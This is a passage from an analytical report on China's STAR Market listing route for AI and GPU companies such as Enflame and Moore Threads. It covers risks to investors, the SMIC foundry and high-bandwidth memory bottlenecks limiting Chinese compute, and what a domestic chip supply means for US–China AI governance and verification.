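The exchange published its detailed fifth-standard rules for AI companies on 17 June 2026, the day of Wu's speech. They cover companies that build, serve or apply large models, and make no provision for chip designers.

An applicant must have released at least one large model and got it into wide use. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's guideline, companies are to support their claims with evidence such as user numbers, recent model calls, downloads and places in the main Chinese and foreign rankings. The guideline's measures of technical quality include robustness and safety. A company also needs a leading position in its industry, a clear plan for making money, and any legally required government approvals before it offers a model to the public. If it does business abroad, it must comply with the rules on technology exports and cross-border data.

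Experienced backers seem to carry more weight here than they did in 2025. The exchange's explanatory note calls investment by senior professional institutions an "important" factor in judging an applicant's standing, whereas its earlier rules called it a reference. The exchange also says that model developers need the stock market partly because they spend heavily on computing power, so part of what they raise will go to whoever can supply them with chips.

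On the same day, the exchange asked for comments on extending the route to the other technologies Wu had named, and to hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces and 6G, according to CCTV News's *Large-Model Companies May Use the STAR Market's Fifth Listing Standard* (2026).

### The risk to investors

Enflame's debut shows why investors might worry. Its shares were issued at 142.18 yuan and closed at 397, valuing the company at 170.8 billion yuan, more than 170 times its 2025 revenue. Enflame raised 6.1 billion yuan by selling 43 million shares at the issue price, but received none of the subsequent increase. The investors who bought those shares had a paper gain of about 11 billion yuan by the close.

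Few small investors are among those winners. About 4.8 million accounts applied for the Moore Threads shares offered online, and the success rate was 0.036%. Everyone else had to buy on the open market, where STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five days. Anyone who bought at the first day's close paid more than five times the issue price for a company that expected no profit before 2027.

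Enflame is also still losing money. Its net loss in the first half of 2026 was 632 million yuan, only 3.6% less than a year earlier, although revenue had nearly quadrupled. Tencent provided 83.8% of revenue in 2025 and, with its affiliates, owns 20.3% of the company, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Enflame wins IPO approval* (2026). An outsider can't easily tell whether Tencent buys the chips because they are good or because it has 5.1 billion yuan invested in their maker. If Tencent switched to Nvidia or to its own chip, Enflame would lose most of its revenue. Moore Threads has a milder version of this problem, since its five largest customers brought in more than 80% of revenue in every period CITIC examined.

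The regulator relies mostly on warnings to protect investors. Each growth-tier company has a "U", for "unprofitable", after its name, and trading screens add a Chinese character that distinguishes new entrants from older ones. Before buying shares in the new entrants, ordinary investors must sign a special risk statement and meet the STAR Market's usual conditions for individuals. Companies must explain in their annual reports why they are unprofitable and what the consequences are, and their sponsors must check that they do. A company that makes a loss and has less than 100 million yuan of revenue in a year gets a delisting warning. The authorities also inspect applicants. On 1 July 2026, the securities industry association picked 21 companies for on-site checks, including several that had filed only days before.

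These measures help investors who don't know that a company loses money. They do little about price, which is most of the risk for someone buying after a 400% rise. Enflame's prospectus disclosed the company's losses and its reliance on Tencent, but investors still nearly tripled the share price.

Earlier listings give some idea of how loss-making companies fare after going public. Of the 54 companies that had listed while unprofitable, 22 had become profitable by mid-2025, which the Shanghai Stock Exchange cites as a success. Caixin's AI-generated digest of Quan's article also counts 22 whose shares had fallen below their issue price, though elsewhere it gives the number as 16. Most of the 54 had up to five and a half years to show results, while the new GPU companies have had less than one.

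Large institutions have been buying. At the end of September 2026, the ten largest holders of Moore Threads' freely tradable shares included units of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, all new to the list. The US Treasury's investment rule allows their purchases because it exempts publicly traded shares. A portfolio of China's national social security fund, the kind of patient investor Wu had hoped to attract, ranked tenth in June but had dropped off the list by September. It may not have sold any shares, because the holding needed for tenth place almost tripled in those three months.

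## Does the money ease the compute shortage, and what follows for the US–China race and AI governance?

The money from these listings adds to China's AI compute only if it leads to more or better accelerators running in data centres. It helps a great deal with design, software and packaging, but much less with manufacturing chips and memory, because the United States and its allies restrict the equipment that foundries and memory factories need.

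### From share proceeds to working chips

The shareholders' money has its clearest effect on chip design. Enflame plans to spend its proceeds on its fifth- and sixth-generation AI chips and matching software, according to Global Times' *Boom in hard‑tech IPOs testifies to China's chip innovation drive* (2026). The company spent 3.68 billion yuan on research from 2023 to 2025, about 1.8 times its revenue, so it could not have paid for this work out of sales.

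Chip software also costs money, but it improves mainly through use. Programmers run their models on Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, which leading AI companies have pushed to its limits for years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

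Moore Threads' software supports more than 800,000 developers, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), but that number doesn't show how many of them train large models with it. Peddie (2026) reports in *Enflame completes China's four-dragons IPOs* that analysts at Maybank Securities consider Moore Threads' software and hardware problems insurmountable in the medium term.

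The foundry is a harder problem. Most mainland AI chip designers depend on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Its rivals abroad print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China cannot buy. SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend processor, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

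A chip designer with 8 billion yuan can outbid others for SMIC's wafers, but it can't buy SMIC the machines it lacks. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Liang and Li (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*) count 15 companies that want the same advanced production lines. SMIC expects the shortage to last through 2027 (Che and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

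The US rule of November 2026 may lengthen the queue, because it ends the transistor-count exemption that Chinese designers of phone, car and optical-network chips relied on at foreign foundries. Zheng Chenye of the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, explains that new designs must now wait for a US decision or move to a mainland factory. Some of the designs that move would compete with AI chips for scarce equipment. Zheng also cites market reports that TSMC has paused affected orders, though TSMC had not confirmed this.

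Analysts disagree about whether the foundry or memory is the tighter limit. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that it was the foundry, and his *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) points to low yields on SMIC's advanced lines. Epoch AI says it is memory, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop holding Huawei back. Both sides could be right if Huawei gets wafers first and smaller companies wait. According to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), competition for SMIC's lines could sharply limit Cambricon's plan to triple its output. Jimmy Yu of UBS Securities told Peddie that memory, capacitors and circuit boards can each also hold up production.

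Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stock in 2026. After that they will depend on smuggling and on two domestic suppliers, CXMT and the smaller XMC. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get three-quarters of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory this year and all of XMC's, which would be enough for about 240,000 accelerators. The remainder would be enough for roughly 70,000 accelerators from all other Chinese designers combined.

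CXMT has plenty of cash, with revenue of 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But it struggles to make tall stacks of memory that work, and US controls cover some of the tools for this, including those that fill the vertical connections between layers with metal. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month for this memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

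Money can buy packaging capacity more easily, because Chinese firms such as JCET have decades of experience and most of the machines that bond one piece of silicon to another are outside US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. However, a larger package wastes more good silicon when it fails.

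Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them in each cluster. Its current system links 384, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. Chips at opposite ends of the larger Huawei system share links that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how much this matters. Electricity is a smaller obstacle. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and the government subsidises energy for data centres that use domestic chips. But a design that needs more chips for the same work adds to the shortage, as the German think tank MERICS points out in *Domestic substitution in AI chips*.

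Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, has never sold shares to the public, so these listings don't fund it directly. Some help it indirectly, such as the listing of CXMT, which supplies its memory. Others fund rivals that compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

### How much compute does China produce?

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to Chinese data centres, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to data from the market researcher IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Nvidia had 34% of the market, Huawei 28%, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia's share had been about 70% in 2024 (Xie, *Survival, not scale*, 2025) and about 55% in 2025 (Peddie).

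None of the four newly listed designers (Moore Threads, MetaX, Enflame and Biren) is among the companies named. Together they have at most the remaining 19%, which they share with every other unnamed supplier. Peddie puts Enflame at 1.7% of the market in 2025.

IDC's figures also suggest that supply is holding the Chinese companies back. Cambricon's 5% is about 100,000 chips in six months, but Chan cites a Bloomberg report that the company planned to deliver 500,000 that year. To reach that, it would have to ship four times as many in the second half.

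Unit counts overstate the domestic suppliers' position because they count a weak chip the same as a strong one. Phoenix's *Nvidia's Share of China's Data-Centre AI Chip Market Falls to 34%* (2026) notes that IDC also did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. Other analysts therefore estimate computing power, mostly for Huawei.

Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed. Epoch adds up the accelerators Huawei can make with memory from each source, for a total of 1.5 million in 2026. It then uses each type's maximum calculating speed to convert output into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. On this measure, Huawei would make 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million.

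| Source | Date | Comparison for 2026 | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei's output, modelled from memory supply, against Nvidia's | under 4% (6% at most) |
| Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* | December 2025 | Huawei's output if it makes 2 million chips, against Nvidia's | 4% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 2026 | Huawei's advanced AI chips against US production | 1–2% |
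| Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* | undated | 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips against its US competitors' output | under 1% |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The two higher figures are for Huawei relative to Nvidia alone, the lower ones are relative to American producers as a group, and the lowest includes only Huawei's newest chips. In all of them, the gap is more than tenfold. Chris McGuire, a former US official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, chose production figures well above public estimates and still found Huawei's share falling to 2% in 2027.

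Huawei's 2026 output also relies on foreign parts that it can't easily replace. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Chinese companies can use more compute than domestic chipmakers supply, because they still buy Nvidia chips, obtain some through smuggling and rent others abroad. Chan told Congress that China's best models trail American ones by "several months or more", a much smaller gap than the one in chip production. He attributes the smaller gap to more efficient models, training on the outputs of American models, and foreign chips.

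### Do the controls slow China or spur it?

McGuire, Chan and Epoch AI write about the chip industry as a whole, so applying their findings to the share sales is an inference. Fewer analysts discuss the listings themselves. Xie, of the consultancy Sinolytics, described them in the title of a July 2025 article as a way for chip designers to survive more than a way to scale up. Stefanie Kam writes in RSIS's *China's AI Start-ups as National Champions* (2026) that the value of these companies depends on whether they can help build a complete domestic AI industry.

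McGuire thinks the controls work and should stay. He argues that equipment restrictions have kept SMIC at roughly the 7-nanometre level and that Huawei can't make enough chips to compensate. The production estimates support his view for the next few years. Chan agrees that the controls slow China now but expects them to speed up its chip industry later. He points out that SMIC is testing a Chinese-made lithography machine of the older type and that a Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the newer extreme ultraviolet type. An article in American Affairs likewise attributes much of the current pressure on Chinese toolmakers to competition with the United States in AI.

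A prototype is still far from mass-producing good chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. If Chan is right about the longer term, funding toolmakers and memory companies will probably matter more than funding another GPU designer.

The controls arguably also made these designers worth investing in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its local competitors have since become "giants" (AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)). Enflame told investors in its prospectus that Nvidia's future sales in China were uncertain and that domestic suppliers' share would keep rising. Chinese industry observers interviewed in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) say the shift to domestic chips is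 irreversible whatever the United States does.

The share price reaction to the November 2026 rule gives some idea of how investors see this trade-off. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which should increase demand for domestic chips, but it also made foreign foundries harder to use. On the day it took effect, Enflame's shares fell 20%, MetaX's almost 15% and Moore Threads' more than 8%, according to Zheng Chenye. Investors seem to have expected the supply problems to hurt these companies more than the extra demand would help them, though the shares are volatile and other news may have moved them.

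#### Would more Nvidia sales hurt Chinese designers?

Huang argues that the controls give China's AI chip market to Huawei, which implies that selling more Nvidia chips there would weaken domestic firms. The best reason to believe him is software, because Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI notes that these companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, so easier Nvidia sales would slow those improvements.

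But domestic designers are short of chips to sell. According to Enflame's prospectus, Tencent wants more accelerators than Enflame can supply. While that shortage lasts, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's compute and takes few sales from Enflame. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says each H200 sold to China leaves one fewer chip for American companies because the H200 uses the same scarce manufacturing capacity as newer chips.

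In the short run, Nvidia sales would probably give China more compute without hurting its chipmakers much. The sales would hurt them later if Chinese customers stopped adapting their software to domestic chips. Beijing can prevent that by limiting imports, as it has done with the H200.

#### Is the money going to too many companies?

When 15 companies compete for a fixed number of wafers, funding another one raises the price of wafers more than it raises the number of chips. Each company also pays for its own circuits and software, and customers have to adapt their models to each one. The Beijing investor Guo Tao told Peddie he expects a shakeout within two years, leaving the companies that can reliably deliver large volumes. Shareholders in the others could lose most of their money.

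Duplication among chip designers has some value because nobody yet knows which design will make the best use of SMIC's limited process, and a better design yields more compute from the same wafer. Enflame's chips, for example, are more specialised than its rivals' GPUs, which may make them suitable for running trained models. Having several designers also gives customers an alternative to Huawei.

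The industry analyst Ma Jihua says in Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) that the proceeds can expand production as well as research. A company without a factory has to expand production through its suppliers. Prepayments and higher prices give SMIC and CXMT more money and more certainty about future orders, so some of the designers' capital reaches the bottleneck. That capital still can't buy the machines that export controls cover. Global Times, the most supportive of these sources, concedes in its comment on Enflame that enthusiasm may have pushed valuations too high.

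### What a domestic chip supply means for AI governance

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies can make them. A government with power over those companies can therefore influence who trains such models. It can block a chip sale or approve it on conditions such as reporting where the chips are. The United States has this power because Nvidia is American and foreign chip factories depend on American tools. Its limits on renting computing power abroad extend that influence to data centres in other countries.

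Buyers of Huawei's chips don't have to accept American conditions. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but Epoch AI estimates it at 880,000 H100-equivalents in one year, many times what one frontier training run requires. If the Chinese government directed enough of these chips to one developer, US controls probably couldn't stop that developer from attempting such a run.

The attempt might still fail, because about half of Huawei's expected 2026 output is a chip with slower memory, designed for one stage of running finished models, and DeepSeek's experience shows how hard training on Ascend can be. The controls more reliably limit how many Chinese companies can train large models, how many experiments they can run, and how many users they can serve.

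A domestic chip supply would also complicate any agreement to limit AI development. If the two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would want to know how many accelerators the other had and where they were. Inspectors could start with Nvidia's sales records for its chips, although smuggling makes those records incomplete. They would need production records from Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers for Chinese chips.

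Outside estimates are too rough to replace those records. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process at least 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Chan cites a Nikkei report that SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's partners aim to increase production from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a year. The two figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled memory on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result "highly speculative".

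The listings could slightly help inspectors check a government's declaration, because a listed designer has to publish its revenue, inventory and dependence on large customers. But it doesn't have to publish the location of each chip, and it can seek exemptions for state secrets. Huawei, which makes more accelerators than all the newly listed designers combined, doesn't face these disclosure rules.

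Production remains concentrated in a few Chinese factories, so monitoring would be practical if Beijing allowed it. The United States, by contrast, can set conditions on Nvidia chips without China's agreement. A larger domestic supply would also reduce what Washington could offer in negotiations, since access to American chips would be worth less to China. But Beijing might be more willing to accept limits that didn't leave it permanently dependent on an American supplier.

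The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI safety talks. Inspectors under that treaty account for nuclear material, and a limit on compute would require a similar accounting of chips. As an easier first step, Chan wants the two countries to consider common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use of AI models, since an attacker could combine American and Chinese models to avoid detection. Neither measure would require the governments to count each other's chips.
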